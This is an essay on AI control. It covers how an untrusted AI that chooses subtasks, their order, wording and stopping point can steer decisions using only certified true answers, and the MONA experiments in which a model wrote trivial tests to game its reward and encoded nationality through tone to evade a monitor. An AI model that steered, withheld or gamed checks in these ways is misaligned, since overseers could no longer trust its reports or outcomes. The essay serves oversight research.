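# Who should choose the decomposition when AI answers certified subtasks

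## What are certified subtasks, and what does choosing them decide?

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions and, as *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines it, acts on the world in no other way. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* compares the oracle with two less restricted designs, the genie and the sovereign. As Grace (2014) summarises them in *Superintelligence 15*, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of possibly long-range objectives. An oracle looks like the safest of the three because it leaves the acting to people, though Bostrom warns that the ordering is less obvious than it seems.

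A system that only answers questions can still give false answers. Suppose the system is untrusted, meaning its users can't rule out that it pursues aims other than theirs. A user who asks it something she could not work out herself cannot tell good advice from bad, and if she follows bad advice, the system has in effect acted through her. One remedy is to accept only answers that come with a certificate, which is evidence that a trusted checker can use to confirm the answer without trusting the system. The checker is typically a program small enough for people to understand thoroughly. Users discard any answer that fails the check, and an answer that passes is correct regardless of the system's aims.

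A certified subtask is a part of a larger project whose answer people accept only on these terms. People hope to complete large projects with an untrusted system by combining many such parts. Someone still has to choose how to divide the project. That choice is the decomposition, and whoever makes it (a person, a fixed program or an AI system) is the decomposer. The AI system that answers the subtasks is the solver. A single system can fill both roles, but whether an untrusted one should is much harder to settle than whether its answers are correct.

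### Why checking can be easier than finding

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. If you search for them by hand, dividing by each prime in turn, you need 23 divisions to reach the first factor, 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The pair of factors is the certificate, and the check is the same no matter who supplied the factors or why.

The gap widens quickly with size. RSA-250 is a 250-digit number from a list of public challenges. Cook explains in *New RSA number factored* that these challenges exist because the security of RSA encryption rests on the difficulty of factoring. LORIA, a French computer science laboratory, announced the two factors in 2020 after computation equivalent to one processor core running for roughly 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the factors in well under a second. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, factored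 the 260-digit RSA-260 and put the cost at about $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026).

Nobody has proved that finding a solution is in general harder than checking one. This is the P versus NP problem, which Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes as the question of whether every problem with easily verified solutions can also be solved efficiently. Factoring might turn out to be easier than it looks. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) reports unconfirmed rumours that an AI laboratory has broken a far larger RSA key. Even if factoring became easy, certificates would remain useful, because one multiplication would still confirm the factors.

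Formal proofs can be checked mechanically, like the factors of 8,051. The author writes every step in a language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI system Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, endorsed the proof about a day later, based on several independent checking programs. Nobody could have read the whole proof in that time. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting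 a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Neither the author nor the audience needs to understand a formally certified answer to know that it is right.

### The provability oracle and the doubt about its usefulness

*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes the idea of the certified answer to its limit. It is an unfinished dialogue by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, written for Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. A character called Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Each time another character, Bob, objects, she narrows the channel between the AI and the world.

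Alice begins with a computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. Bob points out that the system can still manipulate the people who read them. Alice limits the answer to a few bits and fixes the moment of delivery, so that a delay cannot carry a message. She suggests asking which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. Bob objects that nobody can check the answer, so any reply might push the future towards a hostile AI. In Alice's last design, the system gives no advice. People choose a theorem in advance, and the system submits a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics, to a verifier, which outputs a 1 or a 0 before thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work but says the system is now useless.

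*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) gives the reason for throwing away even a valid proof and keeping one bit. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis could be valid and also contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the system more influence. A correctness check doesn't rule out such additions. The groups that checked Alpöge's proof took a related precaution by running their programs on an inert export of it, to avoid any malicious code in the source files.

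Christiano also shows that a user can get more out of single-bit answers than Bob allows. Suppose that the shortest proof of some theorem, written in binary, is 101. The user asks whether the system can find a proof of length 1, then 2, then 3, and gets no, no, yes. She then asks whether there is one of that length beginning with 0 (no), with 10 (yes) and with 100 (no). These six answers give her the whole proof. The system could not choose which proof she got, because the procedure always yields the shortest one, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short. The scheme needs the system to produce a proof whenever it can, and Christiano tried to ensure this with rewards and punishments. He later withdrew the scheme, after commenters argued that separate systems might coordinate to withhold answers. His post also describes a second limit, which incentives would not remove. The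 user writes the conditions that a solution must meet, and if almost everything that meets them is harmful (he imagines that most cures for cancer might also kill everybody), she gets something harmful even though the system answered honestly.

Bob bases his complaint about usefulness on the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. Researchers there rarely know exactly which theorem they want and lack only the proof: "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". Bob guesses that if a box that proves theorems had been available from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but the institute's own would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month. Arbital's *Oracle* raises the same doubt, saying that such a system may be safe to build but that it is unclear how to save the world with it.

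Bob's doubt is narrower than "useless" suggests, because he measures usefulness against the prevention of an AI catastrophe and bases his estimate on one small institute's experience. The box also has more uses than it appears to. A comment under Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* compares it to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true, and engineers can put many design and scheduling problems in that form. Alice's example, the Riemann Hypothesis, has since come true. But this does not answer Bob's question about what people would put into the box, since he had already granted that it would work.

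Alice then proposes that the system suggest the theorems. This worries Bob more, because a system that chooses what to prove can again convey a lot to its users and has many ways to influence what they build, even if every proof is valid. The dialogue ends with a safe system that leaves people the hard part of choosing theorems, and a more useful one that chooses them itself but is no longer obviously safe.

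### Decomposition as the answer

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* responds to the doubt with twenty proposed uses, including an encryption scheme that resists quantum computers, the best possible design for an AI chip, and a chatbot that is provably helpful, harmless and honest. The list generously assumes that the oracle can turn a loosely stated problem into a formal one. Commenters objected that this conversion is the hard part, since an ordinary theorem prover starts from a formal statement and nobody has one for "helpful" or "honest". The author replied that the list refuted the claim that provers would not help at all, and estimated that two or three of the twenty uses would be practical with systems built before a technological singularity.

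The more usual answer is to decompose the project. People cannot formally state everything they want from a chip, a vaccine or a waterworks, but they can often state some parts precisely enough to check, and an untrusted system can work on those. Lu's factorisation was decomposed this way. It used about 4,900 days of computing on graphics processors: 643 to select a polynomial, 3,813 to collect numerical relations and 467 for linear algebra. A composition check tests whether the subtask results together imply what the whole project had to achieve. Here the final multiplication is that check, so nobody has to trust any of the stages, but few projects can be checked by multiplying.

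In an invented example, a town must choose one of three water-treatment plants. It has asked an untrusted AI system for each plant's cost, capacity and energy use, and has accepted only figures with a valid certificate. Lower cost, higher capacity and lower energy use are better, and the units do not matter.

| Plant | Cost | Capacity | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 5 |
| B | 50 | 90 | 7 |
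| C | 60 | 75 | 3 |

Even if all nine certified figures are correct, they don't settle which plant the town should choose. Plant A is the cheapest, B has the most capacity and C uses the least energy.

### The choices around the answers

Getting from the town's wish for clean water to the plant it builds involves seven separate choices. The first is the goal statement, the written description of what the whole project must achieve, and the last is integration, which combines the subtask answers into a decision or a product. The five in between make up the decomposition.

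| Choice | What it settles for the town |
|---|---|
| Writing the goal statement | Whether the town wants the cheapest adequate plant, the largest it can afford, or something else |
| Picking the subtasks | Which plants, and which of their properties, anyone asks about |
| Wording them | Whether "cost" means construction alone or thirty years of operation as well |
| Writing their checks | What evidence is good enough for an energy figure |
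| Ordering them | Which answers are on the table when someone frames the next question |
| Stopping | When the town has asked enough |
| Integration | How nine figures become one plant |

A subtask's certificate covers none of these. It certifies only that the figure is right for this question, as worded, under this check. Integration is a partial exception, because a further certificate can sometimes cover it if the goal statement is precise enough for a composition check. The town's goal statement is not precise enough as long as nobody has written down how much extra capacity is worth in money or energy.

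The wording of a question needs human attention even in mathematics. A Lean checker confirms that the code proves the sentence in the file, but mathematicians who can read that sentence must judge whether it states the Riemann Hypothesis, so the two groups certified the statement as well as the proof, as Mint reports. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a solution to another famous problem, the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with an accompanying Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The harm is probably small, because Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have come up with two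 distinct proofs. Still, anyone who took the certificate as a guarantee of the paper was relying on a check of a different argument.

The town's checks have a similar limit. Suppose each energy figure comes with a calculation that a trusted program reruns. This confirms that the figure follows from the inputs, but not that the inputs match conditions on the town's river in a dry August, unless the person who wrote the check required measurements.

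A project's unverified residue is everything that matters to the project but that no certificate covers. For RSA-260 the residue is tiny, perhaps only whether the factors were worth $414,000. For the town it is large. Even a table with no errors would not cover the taste of the water, the reliability of the builder, how much the town would pay for each unit of extra capacity, or any fourth plant that nobody listed.

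If the town's engineers make all seven choices, an untrusted solver decides little beyond whether to answer, though according to a comment on Arbital, a system can cause trouble just by sometimes declining. If the solver also makes the choices, it can steer, which means changing a project's outcome through choices that no certificate covers, even if every figure it gives the town is true.

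## How can correct answers still steer a project?

The council that must pick one of the three water-treatment plants has nine certified figures but still needs a way to turn them into a decision. Suppose it compares two plants, keeps the one that is better on at least two of the three measures, then compares that one with the remaining plant. A trusted program can confirm each comparison, because each follows from certified figures. The council leaves only the order of the comparisons to the AI system, but that order determines which plant the town builds.

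### The order of comparisons

Plant A beats plant B on cost and energy use, B beats C on cost and capacity, and C beats A on capacity and energy use. Each plant loses to one of the others, so the winner depends on which two are compared first.

| First comparison | Winner | Plant that enters last | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | B | A | A |
| A and C | C | B | B |
| A and B | A | C | C |

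The plant that enters last always wins. To make plant B win, a decomposer only has to compare A with C first. If the council later asks why B won, the truthful answer is that C beat A and B beat C.

The decomposer can even get the town to build a plant that is worse than A on every measure. For example, a fourth plant, D, could cost 42, have a capacity of 58 and use 6 units of energy. D beats B on cost and energy use. The decomposer starts with A and C, and C wins. It then brings in B, which beats C, and finally D, which beats B, so the town builds D.

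Political scientists study the same problem in committees as agenda control, the power to decide which options a group votes on and in what order. The town's three measures correspond to three voters, each with a different ranking of the plants. The central result comes from *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976). *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains it by treating each option as a point in a space with two or more dimensions, such as spending on roads and spending on schools. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. In such a space there is almost never an option that no other can beat by majority vote. Without one, some chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other, so whoever controls the agenda can reach any outcome.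 *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) obtained a similar result under much weaker assumptions about preferences. It added that an agenda can lead even to Pareto-dominated options, such as Plant D, which are worse for everyone than some alternative.

The theorem needs strong assumptions, which Feld and colleagues list. The person who sets the agenda must know every voter's preferences. The voters must judge each pair without considering later votes and must switch for even the slightest improvement. The number of votes must be unlimited. Few human committees fit this description, but a council that applies a published rule to certified figures fits it rather well. The decomposer knows the rule, and the rule does not depend on later comparisons and responds to even the smallest difference.

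There is some evidence from real groups. Plott and Levine took up the question in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) as members of a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Early discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, about which members held strong and conflicting opinions. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda. They also ran experiments with committees that eliminated options in a sequence of votes, and concluded that the agenda alone can control a group's decision within some range of circumstances, though they did not claim to know how wide that range is. A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), considers the effect clearly established for committees whose members could hardly talk to one another. Councillors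 who discuss the whole list beforehand may therefore be harder to steer than these experiments suggest, but a program that processes one pair at a time has no such discussion.

### Voters who look ahead

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that voters often can't protect themselves by thinking about where the votes are leading. In the paper's example, the agenda setter prefers policy w, then x, then y, then z. Three voters rank the policies differently.

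| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

Policy z starts as the current policy, and all three voters prefer it to w. In each of three rounds, the setter proposes one alternative, and a majority vote decides whether it replaces the current policy. The setter gets w as the final policy, even though every voter looks ahead and nobody votes by mistake.

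Working backward from the last round shows why. In that round, the setter will propose her favorite of the policies that can win, which is y if z is in force, x if y is in force, and w if x is in force. In the first round, she proposes y. If the voters refuse, z stays in force with two rounds left, and the same reasoning shows that they will end up with x. If they accept, they will end up with w. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they accept. The voters can't hold on to z, because everyone knows that two of them would give it up for y in the last round.

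The general result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability, which means that for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. Given enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite from any starting point if and only if this condition holds. It almost always holds in the standard spatial model with three or more dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the setter can add more by bundling the current decision with other matters, even settled ones.

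Earlier work was more reassuring because it assumed that the setter announces all her proposals, in order, before voting starts. Voters who look ahead can then limit her considerably, and in the example she can get x at best. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) objects that this result covers only one type of agenda, in which the winner of each vote always faces the next option. The setter has more influence, even over strategic voters, if she can also use the other types common in parliaments. In any case, the reassuring result does not apply to a decomposer that picks each subtask after seeing the earlier answers, because it resembles the setter who adapts her proposals.

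### How to limit control over the order

The simplest safeguard for the town is to compare every pair of plants. This takes three comparisons for three plants and 44,850 for three hundred, which a program can run quickly once it has the certified figures. The council would then see that the winners form a cycle, and that it still has to choose because the rule does not determine a best plant.

A single score removes the cycle. If the council decides beforehand to minimise cost per unit of capacity, B scores 0.56, A 0.67 and C 0.80, so B wins whatever order the plants are compared in. Whoever picks the score now has the influence, so the council should pick it before knowing which plant each score would favour. Using a score moves the choice into the goal statement, where people can at least discuss it.

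Procedure can also limit the setter's influence. Feld and colleagues note that British and American parliaments normally include the status quo in the last vote. Any change must then beat the status quo directly, so the setter gains nothing from a long chain of votes. If the town has already planned to build A and A enters last, only C can replace it. A cap on the number of comparisons also helps, because to reach an extreme option the setter needs more steps or has to jump back and forth between very different options. The number of extra steps depends on how close the voters come to having a stable central option.

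Deadlines favour the setter. Ali and colleagues report that in models where negotiations can continue indefinitely, the possibility of reopening a decision severely limits her power. A town has to build something eventually, so it can't keep the decision open forever, but it should be suspicious of a decomposer that keeps finding reasons to close the matter early.

### When to stop asking

A decomposer can also steer without any cycle, on a yes-or-no question. Suppose plant B needs the river to carry enough water in a dry August. The council thinks there is a 30% chance that it does, and will build B if this probability reaches 50%. The decomposer orders tests one after another and controls only when they stop. Every result is true, and everyone sees it at once.

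There is an exact limit to what it can achieve. Someone who updates her beliefs correctly cannot expect evidence to raise them on average, because she would then have reason to raise them already. The average of the beliefs she may end up with must equal the belief she starts with. Call the starting belief *p*, the belief at which she acts *q*, and the chance that she ends up acting *P*. When she acts, her belief is at least *q*, and otherwise it is at least zero. The average final belief is therefore at least *P* × *q*. Since this average equals *p*, it follows that *P* × *q* ≤ *p*, or

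*P* ≤ *p*/*q*.

For the council, this gives 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If the tests continued until the answer was certain, the council would build B only 30% of the time. The decomposer gets close to 60% by stopping as soon as the council's belief in B reaches 50%, before later results can lower it. Until then, it keeps testing, even after bad early results, unless the tests have almost ruled B out.

Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, derive the same limit for a stream of equally reliable findings. They show that the chance of reaching *q* before falling to a lower belief *r* is (*p* − *r*)/(*q* − *r*), which approaches *p*/*q* as *r* approaches zero. Their main example is a committee chair who decides when to end discussion and call a vote.

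*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) opens with the example of a prosecutor who chooses which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts. He must by law report the full outcome. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so the judge starts with a 30% belief in guilt, and she convicts if it reaches 50%. The best investigation for the prosecutor implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those implicated are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

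She also gains nothing from the investigation. She judges 70 of the 100 defendants correctly by convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also have been right about 70 if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. A full investigation would have made her right about all 100. Similarly, the town could pay for a long series of certified tests and do no better than if it had ordered none.

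The decomposer can also use its control to exploit a middle option. Suppose the council starts at 50%, builds B at 70%, rejects it below 30% and otherwise postpones the decision. A decomposer that wants B built but finds postponement acceptable can stop the tests once the council reaches either 30% or 70%. By the formula of Brocas and Carrillo, the council then builds B half the time and postpones half the time. It never rejects B, whereas a full inquiry would lead it to reject B half the time.

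### How to limit control over stopping

The council can weaken the decomposer by demanding more certainty before acting. The table gives the decomposer's highest chance of getting plant B built, for two starting beliefs.

| Belief at which the council builds | Starting belief 30% | Starting belief 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 60% | 50% | 17% |
| 75% | 40% | 13% |
| 90% | 33% | 11% |
| 100% | 30% | 10% |

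The council must commit to the higher threshold in advance, because once the tests have stopped at 60%, building may look like the better choice. If the council then builds, its threshold is in effect 50%, whatever its rules state.

It also helps if the person who decides can investigate independently. Brocas and Carrillo study a decision-maker who can pay to learn the truth after the other side stops. Suppose this costs the judge a tenth of what a correct verdict is worth to her. If she puts the probability of guilt between 10% and 90%, she does better to pay, so the prosecutor must bring her to 90% to get a conviction without her investigating. His best chance of a conviction drops from 60% to 33%. In the model she never pays, because the possibility that she might makes him supply more evidence. His advantage disappears only when her inquiry costs nothing. The cost of investigating may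 be high for a town facing an AI system that works much faster than its engineers.

Tests that shift beliefs in larger steps also help. Brocas and Carrillo find that the reliability of each finding makes no difference, but they assume that beliefs move in steps so small that the leader can stop exactly at the threshold. If each test is independent and right nine times in ten, one favourable result takes the council's belief from 30% to 79%. The decomposer can't stop at the 50% threshold, and its best chance of getting the council past it is 0.3/0.79, or 38%. A council can do better still by fixing the number and kind of tests before it sees the first result, so that the decomposer can't choose when to stop.

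The limit of *p*/*q* protects only people who understand how the decomposer chose the evidence. If the decomposer privately runs twenty tests and shows the council the five most favourable, and the council takes these for a fair sample, the limit no longer applies, and the decomposer could convince the council of almost anything with true results. Brocas and Carrillo's leader learns each finding at the same moment as everyone else, so his decision to stop reveals nothing about what the next finding would have been. An AI system may well have worked out the answers before it proposes the questions. In that case, what it leaves out may be informative, and the council has to decide how to interpret it.

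### What silence reveals

Suppose the AI system has the correct figure for how much water plant B would deliver in August. The council knows only that the figure is a whole number between 0 and 90. The system can certify the figure or withhold it, and its goal is for the council to think well of B.

If the council assumes an average figure of 45 when the system is silent, the system will certify any figure above 45 and hide the rest. Knowing this, the council should assume that a hidden figure is between 0 and 45, or about 22 on average. The system then gains by certifying anything above 22, so silence implies a figure of about 11. Repeating this reasoning brings the assumed figure down to zero. A sceptical council therefore learns even a poor figure, because the system does better to certify it than to let the council assume the worst.

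The economist Paul Milgrom set out this argument in 1981. Brocas and Carrillo summarise a 1986 version by Milgrom and John Roberts, in which the decision-maker verifies whatever she receives and assumes that anything withheld is bad for her. The other side then gains nothing by hiding what it knows, but it can still gain by not finding out, so the limit on stopping still matters. Certificates help because the argument works only if the system can prove a good figure and can't fake one.

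The argument also depends on the council knowing which plant the system favours. If the system favours plant B, silence about B suggests a weakness. If it secretly favours C, silence about B may conceal a strength, and a council that assumes the worst will reject B, which is the result the system was steering towards. People who use an untrusted system often don't know which case they are in. They also can't always tell whether the system is hiding an answer or has failed to find one, and this problem remains even when people choose the subtasks.

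### What nobody thinks to ask

The sceptical reading fails completely when the council does not know there was anything to disclose. Suppose plant C produces slightly acidic water, which would dissolve lead from the town's old pipes, but nobody on the council has thought about the pipes. The decomposer poses and answers nine questions about cost, capacity and energy use, all with valid certificates. Since the council has not asked about lead, it does not notice the omission and has no reason to suspect the worst.

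Galperti (2015) models this situation with a persuader who considers possibilities to which the audience gives zero probability. In the usual models of persuasion, both sides agree on what is possible and disagree at most about how likely it is. Galperti's persuader can hide the extra possibilities or reveal them as a surprise. After a surprise, Bayes' rule no longer determines what the audience should believe, because the rule multiplies the earlier probability of each possibility, so a probability of zero stays zero.

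The limit of *p*/*q* disappears for the same reason. It depends on a starting belief, and the council has none about the pipes. Using only true statements, a decomposer that wants C built can avoid mentioning the pipes, and one that wants C rejected can raise them on the evening of the vote, when the councillors have no time to work out how serious the matter is.

The council can recover some of the protection by preparing a list of questions before the AI system proposes anything. Engineers from other towns could contribute problems that surprised them. Once "effect on existing pipes" is on the list, the council can see when an answer is missing and treat the gap with suspicion. But the list covers only problems somebody has already met, so it does little for a new kind of plant with a new kind of fault.

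Some omissions have a stronger remedy. If the council worries that a better plant is missing from the table, it can limit its choice to the plants in a public register. A program can then check the whole register and confirm that none of them beats B on all three measures. This works because the register is a complete list of the options, whereas nobody can certify that no better plant exists anywhere in the world. Mathematics and software offer many such lists, but there is no complete list of the ways a waterworks can harm a town.

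### Questions that miss what people meant

The wording of a subtask can also steer the project. For example, a subtask might ask for a program that takes any list of numbers and returns a list in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this condition. Its formal proof of correctness is valid and easy to write, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The subtask should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, which would leave exactly one acceptable output for each input.

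If people leave a gap like this by mistake, a hostile solver can look for an answer they would not want, as with Christiano's cures for cancer. A decomposer that writes the question can leave a gap deliberately and make the wording look natural. Even without a gap in the logic, it can steer the project by choosing one ordinary meaning of a word over another.

The meaning of "cost" can change which plant the town chooses. The figures of 40, 50 and 60 cover construction alone. Suppose that over thirty years each unit of energy use adds 12 to the bill. The full costs are then 100 for A, 134 for B and 96 for C, so C goes from the most expensive plant to the cheapest. C now beats A on every measure and beats B on cost and energy use, so the cycle disappears and C wins in any order. A decomposer that wants plant B can still get it by asking about "cost" in the narrower sense and choosing the order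 that makes B win. Both meanings are common in public purchasing, and the certificates are equally valid under either.

People can check a question more easily than a long answer, because the question is usually much shorter, as it was with Alpöge's proof. Checking questions by reading them is less reliable when a project has thousands of them, each with its own definitions, and an error in any one can change the result.

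A second method is to try the condition on answers already known to be bad. A tester who submits the empty list to the sorting check will see it pass and know that the condition is incomplete. The council could submit an imaginary plant with a low construction price and ruinous energy bills. This method finds only the faults that somebody can imagine, so it works best when the testers did not write the question and have seen similar projects fail.

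### Drift towards checkable work

A decomposer can lead a project astray without hidden aims. If people count or reward certified answers, any decomposer has a reason to choose subtasks that produce them. Research managers can do this without noticing, and an AI system can learn to do it from rewards for certified results, even if it has no preference about which plant the town builds.

The effect can be large because checkable detail is almost endless. The town's study might include sixty certified calculations of energy use at different temperatures and flow rates, and two questions without certificates: whether the builder is reliable and how much the town will grow. Someone who completes only the calculations has finished 97% of the subtasks. The council then has a thick report on the energy use of three plants but still doesn't know whether the builder will finish the job or whether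 the plant will be large enough in ten years.

Research could drift in the same way. If Bob's institute had a box that proves theorems, its researchers might spend less time thinking up new theorems and more on problems they could already state formally. They would publish more and see no sign that anything had gone wrong.

There is little direct evidence for this. Hao and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that AI tools narrow the range of topics that scientists study, which fits the idea that research moves towards whatever the tools do well. But they studied AI tools in general, not systems that give certified answers, so their finding doesn't show that certification narrows a field. A narrower range might also be worth accepting if the remaining topics were the most valuable ones.

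To counter the drift, the town can list at the start which parts of the decision will be left unverified, and reserve part of the budget for them. Before each subtask, it can also ask whether any likely answer would change the choice of plant. A forecast that the town will need a capacity of 80 would change it, because only plant B could supply that much. Refining the figure for plant B's energy use from 7 to 7.02 would not, because plants A and C would still use less, at 5 and 3.

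## What have experiments found when an AI system picks the subtasks or the tests?

In *MONA*, published in January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model to write tests for a program and then write the program. For a sorting problem, the model wrote the same test ten times, checking that the program returned the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 when given that same list. It then wrote a program that returned any list unchanged. The tests were all correct and the program passed them, but it could not sort.

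A model may choose bad tests or subtasks because its training rewarded the choice or because it made a mistake. The difference matters because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but is also better at finding whatever its training rewards. The DeepMind experiment concerns bad choices that training rewards. In two later experiments, a model split questions into subtasks or planned work for other models, and the failures look more like mistakes.

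### How a model came to write easy tests

The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash (released in 2024), worked on short Python exercises described in plain English. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should give. A fixed copy of the same model graded them. A test earned 1 point if its input was allowed and its output was right, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The scores did not account for coverage, which is how much of the problem the tests together test.

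In the second step, the model wrote the program. Its reward was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers also had ten to twenty tests of their own for each problem, which they left out of the reward and used only to measure how good the programs were.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it reward. In its ordinary form, it also credits the program's reward to the tests written before it, so the model learns to write tests that its programs will pass. Farquhar and colleagues observed this during training. At the start, the tests were mostly correct but rather narrow, and the programs contained obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem asked for the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps, the programs had improved, but for a problem about capitalising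 the first and last letter of each word in a text, every test used a single word or no text. By about 500 steps, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times, with a wrong program that passed it. Later it settled on programs that always return the same value.

The researchers trained the model ten times with different random seeds. On average, its rewards were high, but its programs did badly on the researchers' own tests. Anyone looking only at the rewards would have thought training was going well.

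The starting point was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told Gemini that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. Gemini had already had so much training on similar problems that it had little left to learn, and the prompt gave the training something to improve. The researchers believe the prompt subtly changed what the model tried during training. But it doesn't explain the easy tests, since the model still learned to write them in ordinary training without the prompt.

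### Rewarding each step on its own

The remedy that gives the paper its title is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a model to choose its first action so as to maximise the sum of all the rewards that follow,

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …,

where *r*₁ is the reward for the first step, *r*₂ the reward for the second, and *γ* is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Under MONA the model maximises only

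*r*₁ + *a*₁,

where *a*₁ is an overseer's estimate of how much the first action will help later on. The same rule applies at every later step. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer, because a plan earns nothing for working out well in the end.

In the test-writing task, the grade for the tests served as the overseer's estimate. Both methods therefore used the same grades and differed only in whether the program's score counted towards the tests. The table shows why this matters, using invented scores, no length penalty and *γ* = 1. The grader gives full marks to both thorough and trivial tests. Full marks are worth 0.1 because the researchers gave the tests a tenth of the program's weight. The model's program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones.

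| | Grade for the tests | Score for the program | Reward for the tests, ordinary training | Reward for the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial tests | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests, while MONA neither favours nor discourages them. In ten runs with MONA, the model earned lower rewards on average than under ordinary training, but its programs did better on the researchers' own tests. Its tests for the capitalisation problem included whole sentences, single letters and a text containing only a space, and its program for the sorting problem sorted the input.

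Indifference is a weak safeguard, however. MONA gave the model no reason to write thorough tests either, so their coverage must have come from habits it already had. The training may even slightly favor easy tests, because a model makes fewer mistakes in them and so gets better grades. This effect was too weak to spoil the result here, but a model that already preferred easy tests might keep writing them.

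MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit within a single step. In the second step, for example, the model can write a program that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. It can also be rewarded for misleading the overseer about the step she is judging. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They accept that MONA may reduce performance somewhat, because the model no longer learns good plans that the overseer does not understand.

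Gemini 1.5 Flash is far weaker than the leading models of 2026. A stronger model gains less from easy tests on easy problems, since it can pass thorough ones. But it would still gain from easy tests on problems it finds hard, and even a small gain can be enough of an incentive. A program that returns its input unchanged is eight characters shorter than one that sorts it, so it lost 0.016 fewer points to the length penalty. The researchers think this penalty made returning the input unchanged especially attractive.

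### When approval depends on results

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a task in which one model handled loan applications in two steps. It first summarised an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and her nationality every time, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

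A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. After ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4. Its summaries did not mention nationality, but they described the same facts more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and in the second step the model used that tone to make its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's score fell sharply. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

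A mistake in one experiment suggests that the model did not learn to evade the monitor. The researchers had accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality through tone and did not mention it. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

A follow-up experiment changed the source of approval for MONA. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the summary earned approval according to how well that decision scored. The model soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because tone influenced the fixed copy's decisions. Simulating the outcome had made the trick rewarding again, even though it seems a sensible way to estimate whether a summary will be useful.

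Predicting the outcome can cause the same problem if the predictor is too good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an overseer who asks a prediction market how well a summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score without explaining why. The overseer would then approve the summary and reward a trick she had not seen. The safest version they describe is also the most restrictive. The overseer approves an action only if it would help her finish the task herself, which rules out every plan she could not carry out.

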